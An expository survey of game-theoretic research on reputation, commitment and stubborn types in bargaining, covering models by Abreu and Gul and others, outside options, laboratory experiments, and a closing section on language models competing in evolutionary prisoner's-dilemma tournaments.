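If rivals were sure that a flexible leader would sell a lot in some round, the reading from that round would give them no evidence about its type. Later rivals would then behave the same whatever the reading was, so the leader would do better to sell its usual amount. Rivals therefore can't be sure, and a flexible leader must sell its usual amount at least some of the time. A committed leader never does, so the two kinds produce slightly different readings, and over enough rounds rivals learn that the flexible leader is flexible. This reasoning covers the simple case in which behaviour depends only on the current reputation,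 but Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove the result for all equilibria. In the long run one more reading hardly changes the leader's reputation, so a single lapse does it almost no harm, but many lapses together reveal its type.

If rivals see the leader's actions exactly, its first lapse reveals at once that it is flexible, and it may lose the whole benefit of its reputation. This threat can keep a flexible leader acting as if it were committed forever.

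Noisy readings can take a long time to expose a flexible leader. If readings are right 90% of the time and the leader sells its usual amount in only 5% of rounds, its reputation would take about 570 rounds, on average, to fall from 50% to 1%. With a discount factor of 0.99, a round that far away counts for 0.3% as much as the first one. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the player's average discounted payoff, measured from the start.

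An example in Mailath and Samuelson's survey, with the same incentives as the two-firm market, shows both effects. When readings are right only two-thirds of the time, rivals who are certain that the leader is flexible never cut back, and the leader earns 4. If rivals think the leader might be committed and it is patient enough, it can count at the start on an average of at least 4.75. Yet in some equilibria with payoffs that high, a flexible leader almost certainly ends up earning 4 in every round. Rivals who arrive that late get 4 each, while those who cut back in response to a leader who sold a lot got only 2.

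Counterparts may also get hints about a player's type from elsewhere. Mailath and Samuelson examine a case in which everyone sees all actions exactly and also receives one such hint per round. The hints eventually reveal the type for certain, but a reputation can still be worth something. When a counterpart is confident of facing a flexible player, it expects a 5, so a 7 is very surprising and the player's reputation jumps. Applied to the divide-10 game, their formula guarantees a very patient player about 6.4 per round if each hint is right 60% of the time, about 4.4 at 70%, and only about 0.6 at 80%.

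No reputation forms for conduct that counterparts never see. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a seller whose customers first decide whether to buy. Customers who expect poor service stay away and never see good service, so the seller can be stuck with no sales.

Noise can also work in a player's favour when the counterpart is patient. In the punisher example, the counterpart kept alternating because it never saw what would happen if it stopped. Mailath and Samuelson explain that if the player sees the counterpart's moves only through noise, the player will sometimes respond to departures that never happened. The counterpart then learns how the player punishes and loses any groundless fear of it.

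### Who profits from the reputation

When counterparts judge a player only by its conduct, a flexible player does at least as well as a committed one. By copying the committed player's every move, it gets the same responses and earns the same payoff, and it deviates only when it expects to gain. In repeated dealings, Schelling's sophisticated negotiator can seem as obstinate as the truly obstinate man by accepting the same early losses.

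A flexible player may use up its reputation and then rebuild it. Mailath and Samuelson present a simple version of a model by Liu in which each newcomer sees only the previous round. In the two-firm market, a flexible leader would sell its usual amount whenever its last action looked committed, earning 6 in that round. It would then sell a lot in some later rounds until it looked committed again. Averaged over the whole game, it earns exactly 5, the same as a committed leader that sells a lot every round. This version requires at least half of all leaders to be truly committed.

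Reputation therefore does little to make selection favour stubbornness itself. At best, a committed player ties with a flexible one that copies it. It does worse when it meets another committed player or when its fixed demand doesn't suit the situation. But if committed players died out and everyone knew it, the imitators would lose their guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee in the divide-10 game is still 5.18 even if only one player in a trillion is truly committed. That figure assumes that counterparts take a one-in-a-trillion chance seriously and update it without error, which real people are unlikely to do.

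A committed player can come out ahead if fitness counts every round equally. In the noisy market where readings are right two-thirds of the time, rivals eventually become sure that a committed leader is committed, and the leader earns 5 per round from then on. A flexible leader eventually earns 4 per round, and its early gains make up for this only if early rounds count for more. Selection on total earnings over a very long life would therefore favour the committed leader, such as the optimistic firm that keeps selling more than a realist would.

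The gain from a reputation also depends on a difference between the two sides. Mailath and Samuelson observe that two players usually can't both get their commitment payoffs, so any guarantee for one of them requires some asymmetry. In Levine and Fudenberg's model, one side is patient and the other short-sighted. In the result for equally patient players, only one side might be committed. A large firm has this kind of advantage over one-time customers, but neither side has it in a population of equally patient players whose types are equally uncertain.

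## Bargaining with a party that may never give in

In the repeated games above, each round brings a new 10 to divide, so a clash destroys one round's payoff. In most negotiations, the two sides bargain over a single thing, such as a house or a contract, until they agree. Refusing a demand then only postpones the deal, and a stubborn player may do well simply because the other side dislikes waiting.

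### When only one side may be committed

The economist Roger Myerson analysed this case in a 1991 textbook. Two players take turns proposing how to divide 10. There is a small probability that one of them is committed to 7, meaning that it always asks for 7 and never accepts less. The other is known to be flexible. Myerson showed that if both players lose little by waiting for the next offer, the possibly committed player gets nearly 7 in equilibrium. This holds whichever player loses more by waiting, and however small the probability of commitment is.

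Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) outline why in their survey, *Reputational Bargaining*. As in the repeated games, the player's reputation rises each time the counterpart refuses and the player holds firm, so there is a latest date by which the flexible counterpart accepts. Suppose that date is still some way off. The player can get 7 by insisting until then, so shortly before the date it won't accept much less than 7. The counterpart would therefore gain little by refusing the 3 it could have now, and it would lose value while it waited.

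If delay hurts both sides equally, the counterpart will hold out only if it sees at least a 22% chance that the player will back down in the first nine-tenths of the remaining time. If the player holds firm, its reputation rises by at least 29%. The same reasoning applies to the remaining tenth, then to the last tenth of that, and so on. After 19 such stages, a reputation that began at 1% would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. So when offers are frequent enough for all the stages to fit in, the counterpart must accept earlier, and as the time between offers shrinks to zero, it accepts immediately. Each stage is only a tenth as long as the one before, so the argument proves little about how long people who exchange offers once a day would take to agree.

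A patient counterpart could hold out much longer in the repeated games of the previous section, hoping for a later reward or fearing a worse demand. When the parties have only one thing to divide, their dealings end once they agree, so the counterpart can have neither motive.

### When both sides may be committed

In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), each side suspects that the other may never give in. Myerson's result then implies that once a player shows it is flexible, an opponent who may still be committed gets nearly its whole demand almost immediately. Offering a small compromise is therefore about as bad for a player as giving in completely, so a flexible player only has to decide how long to wait before giving in. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition.

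Let $\alpha_i$ be the share that player $i$ demands and $r_i$ the rate at which delay costs it, so that a share $x$ received after time $t$ is worth $xe^{-r_i t}$ to it. Player $i$ can give in now and take $1-\alpha_j$. By waiting it loses $r_i(1-\alpha_j)$ per unit of time. If player $j$ gives in first, player $i$ gets $\alpha_i$ instead of $1-\alpha_j$, a gain of $\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1$. If player $j$ gives in at rate $\lambda_j$, waiting and giving in are equally good for player $i$ when

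$$r_i(1-\alpha_j) = \lambda_j(\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1)$$

The same condition for player $j$ gives the rate at which player $i$ gives in:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{r_j(1-\alpha_i)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1}$$

Both players spread their concessions evenly over time, because no predictable concession or pause can last. If a player were sure to give in at noon, its opponent would never give in at five to twelve. If a player were sure not to give in between noon and one, its opponent would either give in at noon or wait until after one.

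Suppose two players each demand 0.7 and have $r = 0.1$, and each has a 1% chance of being committed. Each player gives in at a rate of $0.1 \times 0.3/0.4 = 0.075$ per unit of time. Only flexible players give in, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be committed.

| Time | Each player's reputation for being committed | Chance that the contest is still going on |
|---|---|---|
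| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 20% | 0.25% |
| 61.4 | 100% | 0.01% |

By time 61.4, which is $-\ln(0.01)/0.075$, every flexible player has given in, and two players still holding out will never agree. Most contests end much earlier, after fewer than seven units of time on average.

Each flexible player expects 0.3, because giving in at the start is as good as any other plan. Together they expect 0.6, so delay destroys 0.4 of what they had to divide. The loss doesn't depend on how likely commitment is. If the prior were one in a million, the contest could last 184 units of time and each flexible player would still expect 0.3.

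### Unequal players and a choice of demands

Neither player gains in this example because they are identical. A small difference between them changes the outcome considerably, because both players must reach a reputation of 100% at the same moment. If one got there first, a flexible opponent would give in at once, so the first player would have waited for that instead of giving in earlier. The player whose reputation would take longer to build must therefore give in at the start with some probability. If it holds out instead, its reputation rises enough for both players to reach 100% together.

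The table changes one feature of player 1 at a time. Otherwise each player demands 0.7, has $r = 0.1$ and is committed with a probability of 1%.

| Player 1's difference | Chance that player 2 gives in at once | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Committed with probability 2% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Delay costs player 2 twice as much | 90% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
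| Demands 0.6 | 68% | 0.51 | 0.40 |

In the last row, player 1 does better by asking for less. A player with a smaller demand gives in at a faster rate, so its reputation for commitment grows faster while it holds out. This effect grows as commitment becomes rarer. With priors of one in a million, player 2 immediately gives in to a demand of 0.6 in 97% of cases.

Abreu and Gul then let each player choose which of many committed types to imitate. As commitment becomes very rare on both sides, player $i$ can secure nearly $r_j/(r_i+r_j)$ if it can imitate a type that demands about that much. Equally patient players get half each, a player whose opponent is twice as impatient gets two-thirds, and agreement is almost immediate. Between equally patient players, one who demands half gives in at a higher rate than an opponent who demands more, so its reputation grows faster and the opponent has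 to yield.

Ariel Rubinstein had derived the same shares in 1982 for flexible players who take turns making offers. But in his model, a side that can make a counter-offer twice as fast as the other gets two-thirds, even if both are equally patient. Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on such details as long as both sides can make offers often.

This result depends on commitment being rare and on players being able to imitate moderate types. Otherwise flexible players sometimes make greedy demands, and the delays remain. If two identical players could imitate only types that demanded at least 0.6, each would expect just 0.4, however rare commitment was. Abreu and Gul regard that case as exceptional, because a slight difference in patience or in the available demands removes the loss.

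The committed types must also be completely inflexible. Abreu and Gul give the example of a type that demands a share but would accept 80% of it. An opponent would then test a demand of 0.7 with an offer of 0.56, and the outcome would again depend on who can offer what and when.

Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by Kambe in which nobody starts out committed. Each player chooses a demand and then, with some probability, becomes committed to it. The players choose demands that add up to exactly the amount being divided, and they agree at once. If one player has a 2% chance of becoming committed and the other 1%, and they are equally patient, the first gets about 54%. In the table above, the same difference in probabilities raised player 1's payoff from 0.30 to 0.50, so most of that advantage came from the fixed demands.

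These results assume that each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy. Fanning and Wolitzky also report a 2012 result by Wolitzky that assumes only that the opponent acts sensibly on some belief. A player who becomes committed to an announced plan with probability $z$ can guarantee itself $1/(1-\ln z)$ of the pie, which is about 0.18 for a 1% chance. To do so, it announces a demand that starts at 0.18 and rises to make up for any delay. With $r = 0.1$, that demand reaches the whole pie after about 17 units of time.

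### What people do

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two subjects named their demands at the same time and couldn't change them afterward. If the demands were incompatible, a clock ran until one side gave in. In some sessions the opponent could be a computer that never gave in, and subjects didn't know whether they faced the computer or a person. In a control treatment the opponent was always a person.

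Subjects made the computer's demand more often when a computer might be present, as the theory predicts for players who want to appear committed. Some instead asked from the start for only what the computer's demand would leave them, and many asked for half. Overall, subjects made aggressive demands more often and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts.

Some subjects may have been stubborn themselves, which would help explain the long conflicts. If 30% of people would never give in to a demand of 0.7, about one pair in 11 would never settle, instead of one in 10,000. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, also read the experiment as a sign that stubbornness isn't negligible. They add field evidence from eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers haggle over prices. Only about a third of those negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many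 ended with no deal.

In an experiment by Roth and Malouf (1979), as Fanning and Wolitzky describe it, pairs had until a deadline to agree on how to divide the probability of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both players, they always split the probability evenly. When it was worth three times as much to one player, agreements clustered around either equal chances or a 75% chance for the player with the smaller prize, which made both players' expected winnings equal. Pairs tended to agree just before the deadline, and some never agreed. Each side may have held out because it could consider its own preferred division fair.

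But people also haggle, which Abreu and Gul's model doesn't allow for, because a player who lowers its demand slightly has in effect surrendered. Fanning and Wolitzky note that in the early experiments, small changes in a demand didn't bring immediate agreement.

### Where stubborn players come from

*Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2003) shows that selection doesn't remove committed players if flexible players' more sophisticated reasoning lowers their payoffs even slightly. This is true even though flexible players can do whatever committed ones do. Like the firms that save effort by always selling the same quantity, a player who always demanded half would avoid this loss and spread among flexible players who split evenly.

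The cost matters because flexibility is worth very little in the waiting contest. A committed player who demands 0.7 does worse than a flexible one only when its opponent is committed too, and by the time that is clear, the 0.3 it could still get by giving in has lost most of its value. In the example with a 1% prior, the committed player earns about 0.000007 less than a flexible one.

In a population of only these two kinds, the shortfall grows as committed players become more common. At $r = 0.1$ it is $0.3z^{7/3}$, where $z$ is their share of the population. If reasoning reduces a flexible player's expected payoff of 0.3 by 1%, the two kinds do equally well when about 14% of the population is committed. If it reduces that payoff by only 0.1%, they do equally well when the committed share is still about 5%.

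That population would not last either, because a player who always asks for 0.3 could enter it and take 0.3 from everyone without a contest or the cost of reasoning. This fits Abreu and Sethi's main result that a stable population containing players who demand $\alpha$ must also contain players who demand $1-\alpha$. The modest players also protect the greedy ones from anyone greedier. A newcomer who demands 0.8 leaves only 0.2 for a player who insists on 0.3, so the two never agree.

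Abreu and Sethi find that, for any demand above one-half, there is a stable population whose only stubborn players are those who make that demand and those who demand the remainder. The population also includes flexible players if the cost of reasoning is small enough. Stubborn players who demand 0.7 and 0.3 can therefore survive together, as can those who demand 0.9 and 0.1. In Ellingsen's result, by contrast, the stubborn players who survive demand exactly half.

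The share of the surplus that is wasted differs greatly between pairs of demands. If there were no flexible players, demands of 0.7 and 0.3 would settle into the same mix as the demands for 7 and 3 described earlier, and everyone would average 0.3. With demands of 0.9 and 0.1, eight in nine players would be greedy and everyone would average 0.1. With 0.51 and 0.49, almost nothing would be lost. Abreu and Sethi likewise report stable outcomes that range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus, with stubborn players most common in the long run near those two extremes. Stability alone doesn't determine which pair a population ends up with.

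### One reputation in two disputes

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player in separate disputes with players A and B, as when a government negotiates with two creditors or a firm with two unions. The central player is either committed in both disputes or flexible in both, and everyone sees every concession. Giving in to A therefore reveals to B that the central player is flexible. In equilibrium, if the central player gives in after the start, it gives in to both at the same time.

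The link between the disputes matters when A or B is more likely to be committed than the central player is, and otherwise makes no difference. Suppose everyone demands 0.7, and the probability of commitment is 4% for A, 2% for the central player and 1% for B. The table gives the equilibrium payoffs, first with equal stakes and then with twice as much to divide in the dispute with A.

| | Equal stakes, separate disputes | Equal stakes, linked disputes | A's dispute twice as large, separate | A's dispute twice as large, linked |
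|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central player | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Player A | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Player B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

When the disputes are separate, B has the weaker reputation and gives in to the central player at once half the time. When they are linked, A waits at first while the other two contend. If the central player gives in now, it settles both disputes on bad terms, so waiting also postpones its payoff from A. To make the wait worthwhile, B must give in at a faster rate while A waits, twice as fast if the stakes are equal. B's reputation therefore grows faster, and B no longer has to give in at the start. If the dispute with A is large enough, the central player has to give in at the start instead, and it does so to both.

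The central player never gains from the link in this model. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that its loss persists even as the probability of commitment approaches zero, provided that the three reputations stay in the same proportion. They suggest that this may be why small creditors who hold out against a government get good terms. But the model fixes everyone's demand at the same share. With two players, a wide choice of demands removed most of the waste, and it might reduce the central player's loss too.

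If A and B can see only that an agreement was reached, not who gave in, the agreement is still evidence that the central player is flexible. The central player may then have to give in immediately in the other dispute.

### Commitments that lapse

In all these models a committed player stays committed. But negotiators often commit only for the next meeting, for example when a union gives its delegates instructions that it can rewrite if the talks fail. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) adds such commitments to a model in which two players take turns making offers. Before each offer, both players announce the smallest share they will accept in that round. A commitment has a small cost that rises with the announced share, and it lapses if the round ends without a deal.

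Suppose two players are dividing 10 and will split it evenly next round if they don't agree now, with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is then worth 4.5 to each. Without commitments, the proposer would offer 4.5 and keep 5.5. With commitments, the responder commits to rejecting anything below 5.5, and the proposer accepts the remaining 4.5 because waiting is worth no more. The proposer gains nothing from a commitment of its own, because it already names the division and would only bear the cost of committing.

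The advantage therefore passes from the first mover to the second. Over many rounds, with negligible costs, the proposer gets $\delta/(1+\delta)$ and the responder $1/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. The responder gets 5.26 of the 10 when $\delta$ is 0.9 but only 5.03 when it is 0.99, so a commitment that lapses after each round gives patient players little advantage. The players agree immediately, whereas in related models with lasting commitments both sides may commit to incompatible demands.

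The result changes when players divide a new surplus in every period and each division sets a precedent. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies two players who do this indefinitely. In each period, a player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share of at least half. If the two commitments are incompatible, that period's surplus is lost. If both players stay flexible, they repeat their most recent division.

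Without the precedent, moderate commitments are pointless. Suppose the fallback is an even split, and compare demanding 0.7 with a plan to demand everything 70% of the time and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the demand for 0.7 yields 0.7, while the plan yields 0.85 on average. An opponent who commits to more than half always clashes with the demand for 0.7, but clashes with the plan only 70% of the time. So players either demand everything or stay flexible, and the result is usually waste or a very unequal division.

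When each division sets a precedent, a flexible player who faces a demand for everything loses more than one period's share, because the next period starts from that division. This gives players a reason to commit to half, even though staying flexible would save the cost of commitment in that period. Pei proves that if players are patient and commitments cost little, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. Players must still occasionally demand everything in these equilibria, since otherwise neither would need to guard against that demand.

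Pei doesn't show that players would reach such an equilibrium. In another possible continuation, after a single division gives one side everything, both players demand everything in nearly every period and destroy most of what there is to share.

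## When the counterpart can walk away

In nearly all of the models so far, a player who disliked its counterpart's demand could only refuse and wait. Now suppose that either player in the divide-10 game can leave and get 4 elsewhere. A flexible player who faces a stubborn one leaves, because 4 is better than the 3 it would get by giving in, so both get 4. Two flexible players still split evenly, because 5 is better than 4. A stubborn player therefore gets 4 whoever it meets, while a flexible player gets 5 when it meets another flexible player and 4 otherwise, so stubborn players die out however common they are at the start.

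If a player who leaves gets only 2, a flexible player still accepts 3 from a stubborn one. But two stubborn players who meet can now leave with 2 each instead of getting nothing. This makes stubbornness less risky, and the stubborn share of the population settles at two-thirds, up from 40%.

More generally, let $w$ be what each side gets by leaving and $d$ the stubborn player's demand. As long as accepting the demand beats leaving, which requires $d < 10 - w$, the stubborn share settles at

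$$s = \frac{d-5}{5-w}$$

So a good outside option eliminates large demands but not small ones. When walking away gives 4, a stubborn player can demand 5.9 and its counterpart will still stay, because the remaining 4.1 is slightly better. Such players grow to 90% of the population, and the average payoff is about 4.2, the same as when nobody could walk away and stubborn players demanded 7.

### Why posing stops paying

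Flexible players can also pose as stubborn, but this too fails when the counterpart would rather leave than give in. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) studies the kind of bargaining that led to a waiting contest in Abreu and Gul's model. It shows that if each side would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, then in the only equilibrium each flexible player reveals itself as soon as it can.

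A simplified version of the argument starts from the latest date at which a flexible player could still be waiting. Suppose the other side demands 7, leaving gives 4, the discount factor is 0.9, and a player who stops pretending to be committed accepts an even split of 5 each. If the other side gives in next round, waiting is worth 4.5 today. If it doesn't give in within three rounds, waiting is worth at most 3.6 today. The player will stay only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the other side will give in within three rounds.

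The other side's reputation then grows at least 1.8-fold for every three rounds it stays firm. After 21 firm rounds, a reputation that started at 1% is at least 61%. The chance that the other side is only posing is then below 44%, so the player leaves.

A poser who expects the counterpart to leave on the final date will give in earlier, because an even split gives it 5 and being left gives it 4. Anyone who still demands 7 just before that date must then be truly stubborn, so the counterpart leaves one round sooner. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so posing is pointless from the start.

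Two flexible players then agree at once on Rubinstein's split, which gives 5.26 to the player who makes the first offer and 4.74 to the other. Neither would leave for an outside option worth 4. The option still protects them, because it changes what each can infer about an opponent who demands 7.

### Late options, one-sided options and milder demands

Compte and Jehiel report a similar conclusion when the option may arrive only later, or when only one side has it. A late option has to be close enough to be worth waiting for. With a discount factor of 0.9, an option worth 4 in two rounds is worth 3.24 today, which beats accepting 3. If it is three rounds away, it is worth only 2.92. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would still beat accepting 3 from 28 rounds away.

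When only one side has a good outside option, the two sides fare very differently. Atakan and Ekmekci's *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets* (2009) analyzes a case where either side may be committed. Suppose a seller can leave for 4, while a buyer's best alternative is worth 3. The buyer gains nothing by pretending to be committed, since the seller would leave. The seller can pretend safely, and gets nearly 7 when offers are frequent. So an outside option that protects its owner from a stubborn counterpart can also let the owner be stubborn.

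The main result also requires that every stubborn demand be large enough to drive the other side away. In *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, Fanning (2022) points out that Compte and Jehiel don't consider more generous stubborn types. In his model, a seller and a buyer announce prices and then wait for each other to give in, and stubborn players may insist on any of a wide range of prices. Flexible players always imitate some of the stubborn ones.

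When stubborn players are very rare, this imitation does little harm. If everyone knows that the buyer values the good at 10 and has an outside option worth 4, the two agree almost at once on a price of 5. The option affects the price only if it is worth more than half the good's value. If it is worth 6, the buyer pays 4.

The outcome is worse when the seller doesn't know what the buyer's alternative is worth. When the alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, Fanning finds that the seller charges about 5, and buyers whose alternative is worth more than 5 leave. These buyers all valued the good above their alternative, so some price would have suited both sides. On average, a quarter of the possible gains from trade are lost.

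Buyers' ability to leave can even help a seller hold its price. Without outside options, buyers who expect a price cut wait for it, and a seller who makes all the offers is tempted to cut the price for those who refused the last one. Fanning describes a 2014 result by Board and Pycia in which buyers who refuse leave at once because they expect nothing better later. The seller then has nobody left to cut the price for, so it can keep its initial price.

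### A laboratory test

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested the main result with 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, each subject had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always demanded 70% and accepted nothing less, and everyone knew this. In some sessions, either side could also leave, in which case each got a third of the pie, slightly more than the 30% the computer offered.

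Subjects played up to ten games with changing partners. The table covers the four main treatments and leaves out the first three games, which Heggedal and colleagues treated as practice. The delays cover only pairs of people.

| Treatment | Subjects | First demands above two-thirds | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, no option to leave | 96 | about 45% | 1.6 |
| Computers, option to leave | 96 | 13% | 0.3 |
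| No computers, no option to leave | 40 | 11% | about 1 |
| No computers, option to leave | 40 | 10% | about 0.4 |

With computers present, the option to leave cut greedy demands by more than two-thirds, as the theory predicts. In the other treatments, 10% to 13% of subjects made such demands. They gained nothing by it when their partners could leave, yet they kept doing so in later games. Heggedal and colleagues consider these subjects truly stubborn. If so, about a third of the subjects in the top row were only pretending to be stubborn.

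Without computer players, the option to leave did not affect greedy demands. Some subjects were still stubborn, so others could have posed as stubborn when nobody could leave, but hardly anyone did. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that posing requires a shared belief about what a stubborn player demands. The computer players created that belief, because everyone knew they insisted on 70%.

Three additional treatments, all without the option to leave, partly support this explanation. When subjects could demand only 50% or 70%, the share choosing 70% rose by 15 percentage points without computers, though the rise was significant in only one of two statistical tests. With computers it rose by 6 points, which could be chance. Telling subjects after each game whether they had faced a computer changed almost nothing, so people weren't posing merely because they could be mistaken for computers.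 But Heggedal and colleagues never asked subjects what they believed, and the treatments without computers were small.

The option to leave sped up agreement but didn't reduce waste. Leaving destroys a third of the pie, and people left more often than the theory predicts. Without computers, partners who left at once faced an average demand of 61%, so on average they gave up 39% of the pie to take a third.

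Heggedal and colleagues explain this by a dislike of getting less than the other side. If each point by which a player falls behind bothers them as much as losing a third of a point, they are indifferent between accepting 40% and leaving, which gives each side a third. If it bothers them as much as losing a full point, they leave at any demand above 56%. People like this deter moderate demands as well as large ones, but both sides lose when they leave. With computers present, 11% of the pie was lost on average, compared with 2% in games that ended in agreement.

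### When the market sets the value of leaving

The experimenters fixed the value of leaving at a third of the pie. In a market, leaving is worth whatever the next counterpart will concede, minus the cost of finding one. Suppose a flexible player leaves every stubborn partner until it meets another flexible player, and each search reduces what it goes on to earn by a tenth. If 40% of the available partners are stubborn, leaving is worth about 4.2, so the player refuses a stubborn partner's offer of 3. If more than 83% are stubborn, leaving is worth less than 3 and the player accepts the offer. If each search reduces later earnings by 40% or more, leaving is never worth more than 3, even when everyone else is flexible.

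Walking away from stubborn partners also changes who is available. Flexible pairs agree and leave the market, while the stubborn players they refused keep searching. Unless the stubborn players give up, their share of the market grows until searching is worth no more than accepting 3.

Atakan and Ekmekci let stubborn players give up when they have little hope of a deal, and find that the problem remains. In their model, buyers and sellers arrive at a steady rate, a small share of each side is stubborn, and pairs form at random. A player can leave its partner and search again, or leave the market with almost nothing.

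Suppose 100 buyers and 100 sellers arrive each round, and one of the buyers and two of the sellers are stubborn. If flexible players traded only with one another, at most 98 pairs could form, and one flexible buyer would be left over every round. These buyers would stay as long as searching was worth more to them than leaving, so they would accumulate. Flexible sellers would become harder to find, until buyers did better by accepting a stubborn seller's terms.

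Atakan and Ekmekci prove that, in a steady market with equal arrivals and unequal shares of stubborn players, leaving is worth no more to either side than accepting the other's stubborn demand. If all stubborn players demand 7 of the 10 available, leaving is worth at most 3. Even when searching is quick, a flexible buyer and seller together expect little more than 6, however rare stubborn players are, so nearly 4 is wasted. In Abreu and Gul's model, most of this waste disappears as stubborn players become rare. It can disappear here too if the stubborn players on one side make enough different demands, because flexible players can then trade with the milder ones and leave the rest. An equilibrium without waste also exists if the two sides have exactly equal shares of stubborn players.

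Atakan and Ekmekci construct an equilibrium that shows where the waste comes from. Suppose buyers are twice as impatient as sellers and 1% of each side is stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's contest, a flexible buyer would give in at once 90% of the time. In the market, it waits and gives in gradually, because it expects only 3 from searching as well. If the seller is stubborn, the buyer leaves at the end of the contest in about 10% of cases. When only one player in a million is stubborn, this share falls to about 0.1%, but long contests still occur and each side still expects 3.

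If one side is more numerous, the smaller side gets the whole advantage. With 110 buyers for every 100 sellers, at least ten buyers must leave without a deal each round, and they do so only if staying is worth almost nothing. Any buyer who has found a seller will therefore accept 3, while the seller can easily find another buyer. Flexible sellers all pose as stubborn, get nearly 7 and reach agreement almost immediately. If some stubborn sellers demand 9, flexible sellers imitate them instead.

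The buyers as a group lose nothing by this. More of them queue when deals are better, so an arriving buyer can expect to do no better than by going home, whether a deal brings them 3 or 5. When a deal brings them 3, the queue is about two-fifths shorter, so the market as a whole wastes less.

These results assume that stubborn players keep arriving at the same rate however badly they do, whereas the calculation at the start of this section lets them die out when they earn less. Atakan and Ekmekci also assume that stubborn players judge their own prospects correctly, and note that overly optimistic ones would have more effect because they would stay longer.

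### Leaving a partner and meeting a stranger

Many relationships last for several rounds, and a player can end one after seeing how its partner behaves. Earlier, a stubborn player gained when the same two players kept meeting, because its partner learned from one clash to demand 3. Suppose instead that the partner can leave and meet a stranger next round, that two flexible players who meet stay together and get 5 each per round, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The partner then does better by leaving after the first clash than by demanding 3 from then on, unless more than 87% of strangers are stubborn. When partners leave, the stubborn player earns nothing, as it did when it met a new partner every round.

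In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player can gain by defecting against a stranger in the first round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defector who meets a new cooperator every round gets 5 per round, while cooperators who stay together each get 3. Suppose cooperators leave any partner who defects, chance separates 10% of the remaining pairs each round, and nobody knows a stranger's past. Defectors who change partners every round then settle at about 24% of the population.

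Defectors don't take over, because cooperators who find each other stop looking for new partners. Defectors make up only a quarter of the population but about 60% of the people looking for a partner, so they mostly meet each other. Cooperators and defectors both average a payoff of 2.6. A public record of past conduct would help cooperators avoid defectors. Without one, the right to leave gives defectors a constant supply of new partners to exploit.

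This arithmetic supports the objection in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* to drawing pairs at random. If pairs were random, 24% of a cooperator's partners would be defectors. Here a cooperator spends only about 13% of its rounds with defectors, because it keeps good partners and drops bad ones.

A stubborn bargainer can also profit from strangers if each gives way at the first meeting. Strangers do so when they recognise or fear that the bargainer is stubborn and have no better alternative. Atakan and Ekmekci's sellers can profit in this way when buyers are plentiful, as could the subjects in the earlier extortion experiment who were able to replace their partners.

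Walking away can build a reputation. *Gambling Reputation* analyses a long-lived player who bargains with a series of short-lived ones and reveals some of its private information when it takes the outside option. For instance, a firm that takes claims to court may reveal how strong its case is. In equilibrium, the long-lived player repeatedly takes a risky and inefficient outside option until its reputation is good enough to make later counterparts give in.

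## Repeated play and selection among AI agents

In the theories so far, the theorist decides whether a player is stubborn. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can read the rules of a game and choose a move. How it plays depends on its training and on its prompt, the written instructions it receives, so researchers have to let it play to find out whether it adjusts to a counterpart. Some researchers have also let the more successful models multiply.

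### Tournaments of different lengths

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In six of them, two language models faced ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, Pavlov and Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, which works like a discount factor of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25 for a player. The prompt gave the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0, as before), the chance of the match ending and the moves so far. The language models made almost 32,000 decisions.

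Each of these six tournaments began with two copies of each entrant. In each of five phases, all 24 players played each other. Payne and Alloui-Cros then multiplied each entrant's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, so the number of copies of an entrant that scored 20% above the average grew by 44% before rounding to whole players.

Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the others used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows results for the newer pair.

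| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Gemini's final copies | GPT's final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Harshness brought no advantage in the long matches. Gemini cooperated only 3.4% of the time in the round after an opponent exploited it, compared with 15.5% for GPT, but GPT finished with one more copy. The clear winner, with seven copies, was Bayesian, a program that works out which of four simple strategies its opponent is most likely to be following and plays the best response to it.

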